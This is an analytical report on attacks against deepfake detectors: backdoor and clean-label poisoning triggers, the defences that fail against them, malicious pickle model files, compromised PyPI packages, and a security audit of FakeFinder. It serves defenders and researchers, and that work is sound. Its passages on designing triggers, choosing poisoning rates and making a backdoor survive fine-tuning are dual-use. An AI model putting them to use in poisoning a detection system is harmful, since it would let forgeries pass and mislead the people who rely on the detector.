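Yuan and colleagues argue that existing backdoors work less well on deepfake detectors because the traces of manipulation are subtle. Their comparison gives this argument little support. With correct labels, Blended, an existing backdoor, had an average attack success rate of 95.98% across four detectors, compared with 97.26% for the new trigger. Blended did better on one of the four, EfficientNet (99.0% to 97.3%). The researchers don't report repeated runs, so the average difference of 1.3 points may be due to chance.

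The new trigger's main advantages are that it is less visible than Blended and harder to copy. However, its pattern must be stronger when the labels are correct. The image-quality scores suggest a typical change of about 8 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 4 for the version with false labels.

All eight detectors learned from collected fakes, so the experiments don't show whether the passcode trigger would work on a detector that creates its own fakes by blending. It might fail there. The researchers found that the trigger survives cropping and compression well, and if it also survives the changes made during blending, the real and fake versions of a face will contain nearly the same trigger and the label conflict will return.

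### One person's face as the trigger

A trigger can also be a picture of a particular person. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes such an attack on face anti-spoofing systems. The attacker chooses one spoof, for example a picture of someone's face on a screen, and uses a neural network to hide features of that face in photographs of live people. The altered photographs still look like the original people to a human viewer, but a face-recognition network rates them as more similar to the person in the spoof. The photographs keep their correct label, "live", and an anti-spoofing system trained on them may accept the chosen spoof as live too.

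The attacker doesn't have to add a pattern when using the spoof, because the face itself is the trigger. But the attack needed a lot of poisoned data. One system, PatchNet, accepted the trigger image every time at an injection rate of 60%, and its average error on ordinary images fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. On another dataset, it accepted the trigger image only 43% of the time at an injection rate of 80%. Few attackers could replace that much of a training set unless they had supplied the set themselves.

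A second system, STDN, accepted the trigger image every time at an injection rate of 50%. According to the paper, STDN's error rate on ordinary images hardly changed, but it rose from 12.7% to 19.1% in the results table, which a developer might well notice. The attack success rate measures only how often a system accepts the trigger image, so it is unclear whether a new picture of the same person would work.

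A similar attack on a deepfake detector could help someone impersonate a particular executive in many videos. It seems possible in principle, since Dong and colleagues found that deepfake classifiers pick up information about identity. But the attacker would have to make the detector accept new fakes of the executive in different poses and lighting, which is much harder than making it accept one known image.

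### How many examples does an attacker need?

Recent work on ordinary image classifiers suggests that clean-label attacks may need far fewer poisoned examples than they have used against face detectors. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) achieved an attack success rate of up to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 by altering 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the training set. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

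Their trigger is a chessboard pattern with one-pixel squares. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so they reason that a pattern in which every pixel differs from its neighbours stands out most and should be easy for a network to learn. The attacker can design it without training a model or examining any data. Liang and colleagues' trigger may also work partly because it is easy to learn, and not only because it reduces the label conflict, since their score favours pixels that differ from those around them.

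An attack can look smaller than it is when measured by the share of the whole dataset that was altered. On a dataset with 100 classes, Yang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 83% by altering 520 images, which was 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class if the classes were the same size. A deepfake detector has only two classes, so if they are equally large, the altered share of the target class is twice the altered share of the dataset.

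It is uncertain whether as few as 20 images would be enough to poison a deepfake detector. Compression or resizing can blur a one-pixel pattern into an even grey. An attacker who supplies finished face crops could avoid this blurring in training, but not when a forger later submits a video.

An attacker who can only post videos also risks the developers making fakes from those videos and copying the trigger into them. Face-swapping methods would replace much of a trigger on the face, but Face2Face and NeuralTextures start from the original face and might keep some of it. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their Xception experiment by adding the trigger to the real videos after the fakes had been made. A real attacker would need access to the finished dataset to do the same.

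A detector that blends its own fakes needs only genuine videos for training, so someone who posts such videos could attack it without altering the finished dataset. But the developers would have to choose enough of that person's videos. At the 10% rate in Liang and colleagues' experiment, that would be 72 of the 720 training clips.

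## Can a poisoned detector be recognised and repaired?

None of the standard methods has reliably removed a backdoor from a deepfake detector. In two sets of published tests, four well-known defences left most of the backdoor's effect in place. Strong blurring nearly cancelled one trigger, but nobody reported how it affected the detector's ordinary accuracy. Most other defences have results only on object, speech or face recognition.

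Developers can't find a backdoor by checking a detector's accuracy on validation data because the data doesn't contain the trigger, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. A tester could add likely triggers to the validation faces, but the 100-bit passcode in Yuan and colleagues' attack has about 10³⁰ possible values.

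A poisoned detector can even score higher than a clean one on a test. Developers often download a dataset and set part of it aside for testing. If an attacker had poisoned the dataset before the download, 5% of the test faces might carry a trigger and a false label. The poisoned detector would give the false label, and the test would count that as correct. A clean detector would judge those faces correctly but be marked wrong, which would lower its score by five percentage points.

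### Screening the training data

Developers could look for poisoned images before training. If a share r of the images is poisoned and an inspector recognises a poisoned image with probability d, the chance of finding at least one among n random images is

1 − (1 − r·d)ⁿ

If 5% of the images are poisoned and an inspector always recognises them, checking 60 images gives a 95% chance of finding one. Checking that many might be enough when the poisoned images have a chessboard in the corner. If the inspector recognises only 1 poisoned image in 50, the chance falls to about 6%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 images.

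The inspector will also suspect some clean images. In Han and colleagues' study of smiles as triggers, 9% of poisoned images and 2% of clean ones were marked. At those rates, a set of 3,000 images with 150 poisoned ones would produce about 14 correct alarms and 57 false ones. The inspector would mark 2.4% of the images overall, barely more than the 2% expected in a clean dataset. Counting the images in each class doesn't help against clean-label attacks either. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* points out that the attacker replaces live faces with altered live faces, so the totals stay the same.

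*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes two older methods that examine the values in a trained network's inner layers for differences that people can't see. Activation clustering looks for unusual patterns in the last hidden layer, where poisoned images may form their own group. The spectral signatures method flags images with outlying values as suspicious, but has trouble with subtle backdoors.

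*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested some of the methods on ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average after the spectral signatures method had filtered a dataset that was 0.5% poisoned, and 95% of the time when it was 20% poisoned. Metasift, which is meant to select a clean subset of the data before training, held attack success on ImageNet to 1% or less and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, with the same default settings, it left the classifiers only 9% to 13% accurate. Because these results on photographs of objects are so uneven, developers can't assume that either method would work on faces.

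### Watching how the network learns

Networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn the real task, because the trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label. In anti-backdoor learning, the developer therefore trains the network briefly and isolates the examples with the lowest loss. After further training, the developer raises the loss on those examples so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and its label.

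Anti-backdoor learning depends on isolating the images that carry the trigger, but a genuine face that is easy to classify may also reach a low loss early. When Yuan and colleagues tested the method, they isolated 10% of the data although only 5% carried the trigger, so at least half of the isolated images didn't have it. If a detector blends its own fakes, the label conflict may also make it learn the trigger more slowly.

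### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a finished detector can't screen its training data, but can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, takes each class t in turn and searches for a small patch that moves clean images into it:

min_{m,u} E[L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u), t)] + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image, u is the candidate pattern and m is a mask that controls where the pattern replaces the image. The loss L is low when the classifier f puts the altered image in class t. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the method treats that patch as a likely trigger. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains how to repair the model. The developer adds the reconstructed trigger to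 clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them.

A deepfake detector has only two classes, so there is nothing to compare an unusual result with. If the search finds a patch of 12 pixels for "real" and one of 80 pixels for "fake", the detector may have a backdoor, or "real" may simply be the easier answer to produce.

Xiang and colleagues designed a test that examines each class separately. For each clean fake, the defender finds the smallest change that makes the detector call it real, then tries the same change on the other fakes. The average share of those fakes that also flip is the *expected transferability*, or ET. If one trigger works on every fake, a change that flips one should flip most of the others. Without a backdoor, each image usually needs its own change. The researchers show that

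ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

P_both is the probability that, for two random fakes, the change found for each also flips the other. P_neither is the probability that neither change works on the other image. For example, if P_both is 10% and P_neither is 70%, ET is 0.2. If a backdoor raises P_both to 85% and lowers P_neither to 5%, ET is 0.9. Xiang and colleagues report a backdoor when ET is above 0.5. They found that this threshold worked well on six standard image datasets, but they did not test it on deepfake detectors.

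The test could raise false alarms on a clean detector. It assumes that a change that works on many images must be much larger than one that works on a single image. This may not hold for deepfakes, because traces of manipulation are so faint that one slight change might hide them in many fakes at once. Sun and colleagues built their trigger by searching for such a change. Neural Cleanse can make a similar mistake on ordinary classifiers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that it found highly successful "triggers" for classes without a backdoor, including a pattern on CIFAR-10 that looked like an aeroplane.

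Triggers that vary by image cause the opposite problem. Yuan and colleagues' pattern depends on the face as well as the passcode, so a change that flips the detector's verdict on one face may have no effect on another. ET could then stay below one half even though the backdoor works. Neural Cleanse is also designed to find small local patches, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), and sometimes misses even those because its reconstructions are too large and scattered. Other methods make different assumptions, but *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a method suited to one kind of trigger may fail on another. In Abad and colleagues' tests, trigger-reconstruction methods detected successful attacks that used simple patches but missed successful clean-label attacks that used the Narcissus trigger.

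Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, looked for triggers that a person could wear, such as sunglasses or a hat. Their program reconstructs a rough pattern, then searches pictures of accessories for the best match. It put an object of the right type and colour among its top five guesses for 74% of 50 poisoned networks, compared with 56% for a program that tried every object in many positions. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the figures fell to 20% and 0% respectively.

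Deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all was harder. Raj and colleagues tested 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks, and report that they flagged 94% of the poisoned ones and half of the clean ones. They don't explain the 94%, which can't be a simple count of ten networks. They suggest that some of the false alarms were unintended weaknesses that behave like backdoors. Even so, a developer who scanned 100 downloaded networks, one of them poisoned, would have to investigate about 50. The method applies only to face recognition so far, and it wouldn't find a wide smile or a faint pattern because neither is in its collection of objects.

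### Repairing the weights

Several methods try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The simplest is fine-tuning on clean data. Training a network on new data tends to weaken what it learned earlier, so fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. But clean faces don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly train the detector to stop responding to it. If the detector already classifies those faces well, fine-tuning also changes its weights little, and the backdoor can survive.

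In fine-pruning, the developer runs clean faces through the detector, removes the least active neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) from one layer and fine-tunes the rest. This assumes that the neurons responsible for the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images. In *neural attention distillation*, the developer fine-tunes one copy of the detector on clean data and uses it as a teacher. A second copy, the student, then trains on clean data while an additional loss term pushes its inner layers to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher's do.

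Yuan and colleagues tested these three methods and anti-backdoor learning on their own attack. They fine-tuned on clean data equal to 5% of the dataset, and for fine-pruning they first removed 99% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Liang and colleagues used nearly the same settings on Shiohara and Yamasaki's self-blending detector, but isolated only 1% of the data for anti-backdoor learning. A lower attack success rate in the table means a better defence, as does a BD-AUC closer to 50%.

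| Defence | Attack success, true labels (Yuan) | Accuracy, true labels (Yuan) | Attack success, false labels (Yuan) | BD-AUC (Liang) | AUC (Liang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 89.0% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 85.3% | 91.7% |
| Attention distillation | 94.5% | 97.3% | 100% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
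| Anti-backdoor learning | 84.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 81.2% | 91.1% |

No defence reduced the success rate of the attack with false labels by even one percentage point. Anti-backdoor learning worked best against both attacks with correct labels, but 84% of fakes with Yuan and colleagues' trigger still passed as real. In Liang and colleagues' test, fakes with the trigger had an average fake score of 16% before any defence and between 12% and 17% afterwards. The repaired detectors were about as accurate as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

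The results suggest why two of the methods failed. In attention distillation, the student model learned from the fine-tuned detector, whose backdoor still worked 98.7% of the time. Fine-pruning left only 1% of one layer's neurons, yet the detector remained 97.8% accurate and the backdoor still worked 89% of the time. The remaining neurons probably served both normal detection and the backdoor, in which case removing inactive neurons could not separate the two.

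### How much weight the failures can bear

Both sets of tests come from researchers who were presenting a new attack and had little reason to improve the defences. They took their settings from a benchmark for general image classification. Abad and colleagues also used default settings in their comparison, and concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be. On CIFAR-100, attention distillation left average attack success rates of 20% to 33%, so it can work much better than it did against Yuan and colleagues' trigger.

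Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures: the defences don't suit deepfake detection, and the new trigger is unusually hard to remove. They can't tell these explanations apart because they didn't run the same defences on a detector poisoned with a simple trigger, such as a patch in the corner. If fine-tuning also failed to remove the patch, the problem would be mainly the defence or its settings, whereas success would suggest that the new trigger was more responsible.

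Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Neither team of attackers reports repeated runs for its defence tests, so the fall from 96.6% to 94.5% after attention distillation is only weak evidence that this defence helps.

The same caution applies to published successes. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. When Abad and colleagues tested defences against the clean-label Narcissus attack on CIFAR-100, the ones that stopped the attack best reduced accuracy to below 10%.

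The tests on face detectors are good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on an off-the-shelf repair, but much weaker evidence that nobody could design a repair for deepfake detectors. Until someone does, a developer who suspects poisoning would do better to discard the weights and train again on data from a trusted source.

### Filtering what users submit

A service can also try to stop the trigger when someone submits a file, which is useful to a company that rents a detector and can't inspect its weights. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for systems that locate objects in pictures, requires such a filter to neutralise the trigger and keep the system useful on ordinary inputs. *BDFirewall* (2025) distinguishes filters that reject suspicious inputs from those that try to clean them, and judges earlier cleaning methods unsatisfactory.

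STRIP, which *SpeechGuard* lists among the existing defences, belongs to the first group. It overlays other images on the submitted one and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If the submitted image contains a strong trigger, the answer may stay the same whichever image is overlaid. A deepfake detector, though, could mistake two overlaid faces for a badly blended fake. A triggered fake that kept getting the answer "real" might then stand out, but a genuine face with a trigger for "fake" would not, because overlaid clean faces would be called "fake" too. No published work appears to have tested this.

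Wahida and colleagues propose a filter for face recognition called TrueBiometric. Five vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures, vote on whether an image contains a trigger. If most of them flag one, TrueBiometric adds small, calculated changes to the image until the recognition system stops misidentifying the person. The researchers claim 100% success in detecting and correcting poisoned images on three face datasets, both in training data and in submitted images.

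That result probably wouldn't carry over to a deepfake detector. TrueBiometric targets realistic triggers such as make-up, hats and glasses, which a vision-language model can recognise and describe. Such a model may not notice a pattern that changes each pixel by a few levels. The correction step is also a problem because, with only two classes, moving an image out of its current class reverses the verdict. A genuine face that the models flagged by mistake would therefore come out as fake.

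Blurring is the only input filter that has shown promising results on a poisoned deepfake detector. Yuan and colleagues applied Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, to 512-pixel faces before giving them to a poisoned F3Net detector. The attack success rate fell quickly as the blur increased, and at a radius of 11 the trigger had almost no effect. They think averaging breaks up the trigger's pattern. Random noise damaged the pattern much less.

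Strong blur also removes skin texture, eyelashes and the sharp edges around teeth and hair. Yuan and colleagues argue that few people would use it because it makes faces look noticeably worse. That is a good reason not to blur the video people watch, but a service could blur only a private copy for the detector.

The more serious drawback may be that blur weakens detection. F3Net relies on traces of manipulation in an image's fine detail, and blur could remove those traces along with the trigger. Yuan and colleagues report how blur affects the attack but not how it affects accuracy on faces without the trigger. The attack success rate can be low even when the detector is useless. For example, if blurring made F3Net classify every face as real, a trigger meant to make genuine faces look fake would have a success rate of 0%, but every ordinary fake would pass.

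A proper test would therefore measure the detector on genuine and fake faces, with and without the trigger, before and after blurring. If blurring cut the attack success rate from 98% to 5% but lowered the share of ordinary fakes caught from 95% to 60%, forgers could get 40% of their fakes through without any trigger. Retraining the detector on blurred faces might recover some accuracy, but if the poisoned images were still in the training data, the network could learn the blurred version of the trigger. An attacker who expected blurring could choose a coarser trigger, such as a wide smile.

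## How can a compromised open-source model or library reach a detector?

Teams that build deepfake detectors download most of the parts, so a malicious part can arrive through an ordinary installation. It may contain code that runs on the team's computers, where it can steal passwords or change what the detector does. Or it may contain a neural network with a backdoor, which runs no code but misclassifies faces that carry a mark chosen by the attacker. Since 2022, attackers have put malicious code into several popular machine-learning packages, though none of the published accounts mentions a deepfake detector. The evidence for backdoors in downloaded networks comes from experiments.

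### What a team downloads

To build a detector like Cao and Gong's, a team needs a library for building and training neural networks, such as PyTorch, as well as a pretrained network, a face extractor, a video decoder and a dataset. The team might instead start from the weights of a published detector, or download everything as a *container image*, which packages a program with the system files, libraries and settings it needs.

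| Download | What malicious code in it could do | What it could do without malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | Run when the team opens the file, if the format allows it | Bring a backdoor into the classifier, if fine-tuning leaves it intact |
| Published detector weights | Run when the team opens the file, if the format allows it | Let through any fake that has the trigger |
| Face extractor | Copy the faces it crops, or skip chosen ones | Fail to find a face that has a trigger, if it uses a backdoored network |
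| Video decoder | Copy uploads, or replace frames before the classifier receives them | Little, because it usually has no learned weights |
| Machine-learning framework | Read or change the weights, the training data and the scores | Little, because the weights come from elsewhere |
| Dataset archive | Run if the archive includes a loading script | Poison the classifier through altered images or labels |
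| Container image | Anything that the programs inside it can do | Include a backdoored network among its files |

Dataset archives consist mostly of pictures, but some can be harmful because they come with scripts that unpack or convert the files. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to enter part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the site's public models or datasets.

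Malicious code and backdoored networks need different checks. A malware scanner looks for suspicious instructions, so it can miss a backdoor that exists only in the network's weights. Testing the classifier on thousands of faces wouldn't reveal a script that copies the team's passwords. Malicious code gives an attacker more options, since an attacker who can run programs on the host can also replace the weights with a backdoored set.

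### Why opening some weights files runs code

Weights are numbers, so a program can read them from a file without running any code the file contains. But developers often want to save more than the weights, such as the structure of the network or the state of an unfinished training run. Python, the language most of them use, has a standard format for this called *pickle*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of these make the loading program find a function by name and call it. These instructions normally create an array and fill it with weights, but an attacker can write a file that names a function that runs commands on the computer. The loading program will call that function while reading the file, before the network classifies any faces.

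*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) contrasts such formats with ones that store only weights. A weights-only file lists the name, shape and values of each array, and the loading program copies the values into a network the developer has already set up. The file cannot specify function calls, so it could run code only through a bug in the loading program.

A developer who downloads a weights-only file still has to get the code that sets up the network. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that weights-only formats merely shift the problem of trust, because code from an unverified source brings back the same risk. Researchers who publish a detector usually put its code and weights on the same page, so a team could choose the safer weights file and then run a script from the same unverified source.

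Some frameworks have safeguards for the riskier formats. Keras has a "safe mode" that blocks pickled code in its newer files, but not in its older HDF5 format. PyTorch has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but calls only functions on an approved list.

Some harmless models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. *PickleBall* (2025) sampled online repositories of pickle models and found that 15.4% of them contained a model the restricted loader could not open. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The documentation for one of the models, which recognises names in English text, uses a library called Flair to load it. Flair switches off the restricted loader, so someone who follows the instructions may never learn that the protection existed. Hugging Face's scanner also marks parts of this harmless file as suspicious. Developers who often see false warnings like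 this may ignore a warning about a malicious model.

The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw. A researcher quoted in the *PyTorch* advisory from OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, notes that PyTorch's documentation described the loader as safe, but reports getting it to run code anyway. According to OSV (2025), the flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. A detector released with a 2022 paper and still tied to that year's version of PyTorch would therefore have the flaw.

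### Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

Converting a model to a weights-only file prevents it from running code when loaded, but keeps any backdoor in the weights. Whether the backdoor survives further training probably depends on what the network originally learned to do.

A backdoor in a published deepfake detector has a good chance of surviving fine-tuning, because the network already sorts faces into real and fake. In the repair tests described earlier, fine-tuning on clean faces barely weakened the backdoors built by Yuan and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. Both teams used little clean data, however, so a developer who trained for longer on a large new dataset might weaken the backdoor more.

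A backdoor in a general-purpose network is harder to carry over into a detector. Suppose an attacker publishes a version of Xception that classifies any photograph with a small chessboard as a goldfish. Cao and Gong's procedure replaces the last layer, including its "goldfish" output, with a new one that has only two classes, real and fake. The inner layers may still respond to the chessboard, but the backdoor works only if the new last layer links that response to one of those classes.

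A simplified calculation shows what happens while the team trains only the new layer. The layer multiplies each inner value hⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and converts the sum into p, the probability that the face is fake. One training step changes each weight by

Δwⱼ = −η (p − y) hⱼ

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real face, and η is the size of the step. If a particular hⱼ responds only to the chessboard, it is zero for every clean face, so its weight stays at the random value it started with. The finished detector may still react to a chessboard, but that random value determines whether the reaction makes a face look more real or more fake. The attacker can't choose it.

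A more careful attacker could get around this by training the network to produce nearly the same inner values for any picture with the trigger as for one chosen genuine face. Any last layer the developers added would then receive nearly the same numbers for both pictures and give them nearly the same score. If the detector rated the genuine face as real, it would also pass fakes with the trigger.

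This should work best when developers leave the borrowed layers unchanged. Cao and Gong then trained the whole network, which could make the two sets of inner values diverge. Yuan's and Liang's results don't show whether it would, because their detectors had the same task and the same two classes before and after fine-tuning. There is therefore more reason to distrust published detector weights than a general-purpose network. But a backdoor in a popular general-purpose network could reach many detectors if it survived fine-tuning.

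### How malicious packages have reached developers

Python developers install most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. In December 2022, an attacker published a package there called torchtriton. PyTorch's "nightly" version, a preview the team rebuilds regularly, depended on a different package with the same name, which the team hosted on its own site. The installer gave the PyPI copy priority.

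PyTorch stated that the stable version was unaffected and that the malicious code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. That limited the damage, but researchers who wanted a feature not yet in the stable version would have been among those at risk. The team later renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

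Two years later, an attacker got malicious code into the genuine Ultralytics package, which developers use to find and classify objects in pictures. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker first got the project's automated build system to add the code to two releases. After the maintainers published two clean versions, the attacker uploaded two more malicious ones. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) attributes the second pair to an unrevoked access token, possibly left over from an older publishing method. The malicious code in that pair was in the PyPI package but not in the project's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it.

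One of the malicious versions sent data from infected machines to a free logging service that kept only the first 100 requests. Requests from Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Schulz and colleagues found that many came from automated build systems and containers. A detector distributed as a container image can still contain a malicious package after its removal from PyPI, because the removal doesn't change images that people have already built.

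Some users also suspected Ultralytics' model files, because scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several of them. Schulz and colleagues examined the files and concluded that the flags were false alarms. The attacker had changed only the Python code.

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs dates the attacks to 24 and 27 March and stresses that these were the real packages, not imitations. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to an access token exposed through Trivy, a tool for finding security problems. The malware searched each computer for more credentials, including any that would let the attackers publish malicious versions of other packages, so a single installation could spread the attack to other projects.

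People and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. So nearly half of the installations probably took the newest version, and the rest were presumably set to install an older one. The number of infected computers is unknown because one automated system can download the same package many times.

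The incident closest to a deepfake detector came a month later, when attackers published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package that simplifies the training of neural networks. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) lists teams that build image classifiers among those that often depend on the package. *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave* (Plate, 2026) puts the package's downloads at about 8 million a month.

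Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the second version appeared 13 minutes after the first, with small changes that helped it avoid detection. A developer who updated because the first version looked suspicious would have installed the same malware again. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account, but the maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation on 12 May. The maintainers told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace all exposed passwords and keys, and rebuild affected systems from a clean state.

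An attacker can also imitate a model instead of breaking into a real project. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that copied the description of an OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, almost word for word. The copy added an instruction to run a loading script, which appeared to train a model while it downloaded malware. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

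Those downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the figure, and 657 of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository had names that followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. The malware also worked only on Windows. Still, a repository's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe, and a scanner that checked only weights files would have missed the script. An attacker could imitate a well-known detector in the same way, by copying the title and results of its paper.

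| Compromised download | When people could get it | When the malicious code ran | What it did | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, through PyTorch nightly | 25–30 December 2022 | On import | Uploaded system details, stored settings and files from the user's home folder, including login keys | PyTorch |
| Ultralytics, four versions | Over 12 hours between 4 and 7 December 2024 | On import, or when a program set up a model | Three versions mined cryptocurrency and one uploaded stored settings, which can include passwords | Schulz and colleagues |
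| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes in March 2026 | On installation | Stole credentials and files | PyPI |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes in March 2026 | On installation | Stole credentials and files | PyPI |
| PyTorch Lightning, two versions | Part of 30 April 2026 | On import | Stole credentials and tried to publish infected versions of other packages | Sonatype |
| Imitation of Privacy Filter | Until shortly after its discovery on 7 May 2026 | When a user ran the script | Stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other files | HiddenLayer |

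None of these accounts mentions a deepfake detector, but they probably wouldn't even if an attack had reached one, because they give download counts and describe the malware but mostly don't identify the products that used the packages. The attackers wanted money or credentials, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they tried to change any classifier's output.

Stolen credentials could be the most damaging result for a detector's developers. A key to the team's cloud storage might let an attacker download private training footage. If the key also gave write access, the attacker could replace the detector's weights or alter the training data before the next round of training. The detector would then remain backdoored long after the team removed the malicious package.

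### Why detectors are exposed

A deepfake detector has to open files from strangers because those are what its users submit. The video decoder processes each file before the classifier can analyze it, and video formats are complicated enough that decoders sometimes have accidental bugs. A specially made file can exploit such a bug to crash the detector or run code on the host. The attacker doesn't have to compromise the library beforehand, because an unmodified version with a known flaw is enough.

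A malicious library is also more useful to an attacker if the detector accepts uploads from the public. Code hidden in a decoder could stay inactive during testing and start working only when a particular video arrived. In many products, an outsider would struggle to get such a trigger to a company's internal server, but anyone can send a video to a public detector.

Much of a detector's code comes from researchers who published it so others could check their results, or from teams who wrote it to win competitions, and neither group meant to run a public service. In a system like FakeFinder, which combines classifiers from outside teams, each classifier can have its own face extractor and PyTorch version. The engineers who later maintain the system may not know why a package is there or whether they can safely update it.

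Teams that keep using old software versions remain exposed to flaws like the one in PyTorch's restricted loader. But if they always install the newest version, they may download a malicious release in the few hours before anyone notices it, as many LiteLLM users did. Updating can also change a detector's verdicts without any attacker, for example if a new face extractor crops faces more tightly than the one used in training, so teams have a reason to delay security updates until they have time to retest the detector.

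## What did a security audit of a working detector find?

IQT Labs audited its own deepfake detector, FakeFinder, between July and September 2021, in what appears to be the only public security audit of such a tool. IQT Labs was part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The auditors found that someone with no account and no knowledge of machine learning could run code on FakeFinder's server because of a mistake in how it saved uploaded files.

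The audit is five years old and FakeFinder was a prototype, so it is weak evidence of how secure commercial detectors are now. The auditors were also colleagues of the people who built the tool. *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*, an O'Reilly article by the law firm that ran the bias tests, distinguishes audits, which independent outsiders usually conduct against a set standard, from assessments, which are more informal and cooperative. IQT Labs followed a published standard, the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community, but its security review was closer to an assessment. The team had not reviewed an AI tool before, and it covered security, ethics, bias and user experience in three months.

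### Six models behind one interface

FakeFinder uses six outside models. Five were the top performers in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, and the sixth, Boken, won a similar contest, the DeeperForensics Challenge. Each model has its own code, libraries and weights.

Users submit a video through a web page or a programming interface (API). The API server puts the video in cloud storage and sends it to the models the user chose, which run on separate machines. The user then gets a score from each model and a collective score.

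FakeFinder needed at least eight cloud servers. IQT kept the model weights on a shared drive so that developers could install retrained weights without rebuilding the rest of the software. A separate registry held the container images, which FakeFinder used to start extra servers for large batches of videos. This setup made the system easy to update and expand, but one altered weights file or container image could affect many servers.

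### How the auditors looked for flaws

Brennen and Ashley began by listing the libraries in each part of the system, along with their version numbers, because the models often needed different versions of the same library. They checked the list against public databases of known vulnerabilities. They then checked whether an attacker could exploit each vulnerability in FakeFinder, since a flaw in a function that FakeFinder never calls, for example, may be harmless.

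They then reviewed the cloud configuration. The services could interact in too many ways to check them all, so the auditors examined only the documented set-up, which tells users to give the model servers read-only access to stored files and container images. Brennen and Ashley worried that users who could not create such a restricted role would give the servers their own, broader permissions. An intruder on a model server could then alter the stored weights or the images. They call granting these broader permissions a common mistake, but do not report finding it in a real installation.

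In *fuzzing*, a tester sends a program many unusual or malformed inputs to see whether any make it fail. The auditors did not try this because there were few ready-made tools for generating a wide variety of video frames, and they had no time to build one. The video decoder therefore got little testing beyond the search for known vulnerabilities.

Finally, Ashley, a software engineer, read through the code. This was slow work, but it uncovered the most serious flaw.

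### Two ways in

The API server did not check the type of uploaded files, and it saved a temporary copy of each one under the user's file name without checking the name either. An attacker could therefore save a file outside the intended folder and replace part of FakeFinder's own code. The server was also running in debug mode, a developer setting that reloads the program whenever its code changes, so it would start running the attacker's version.

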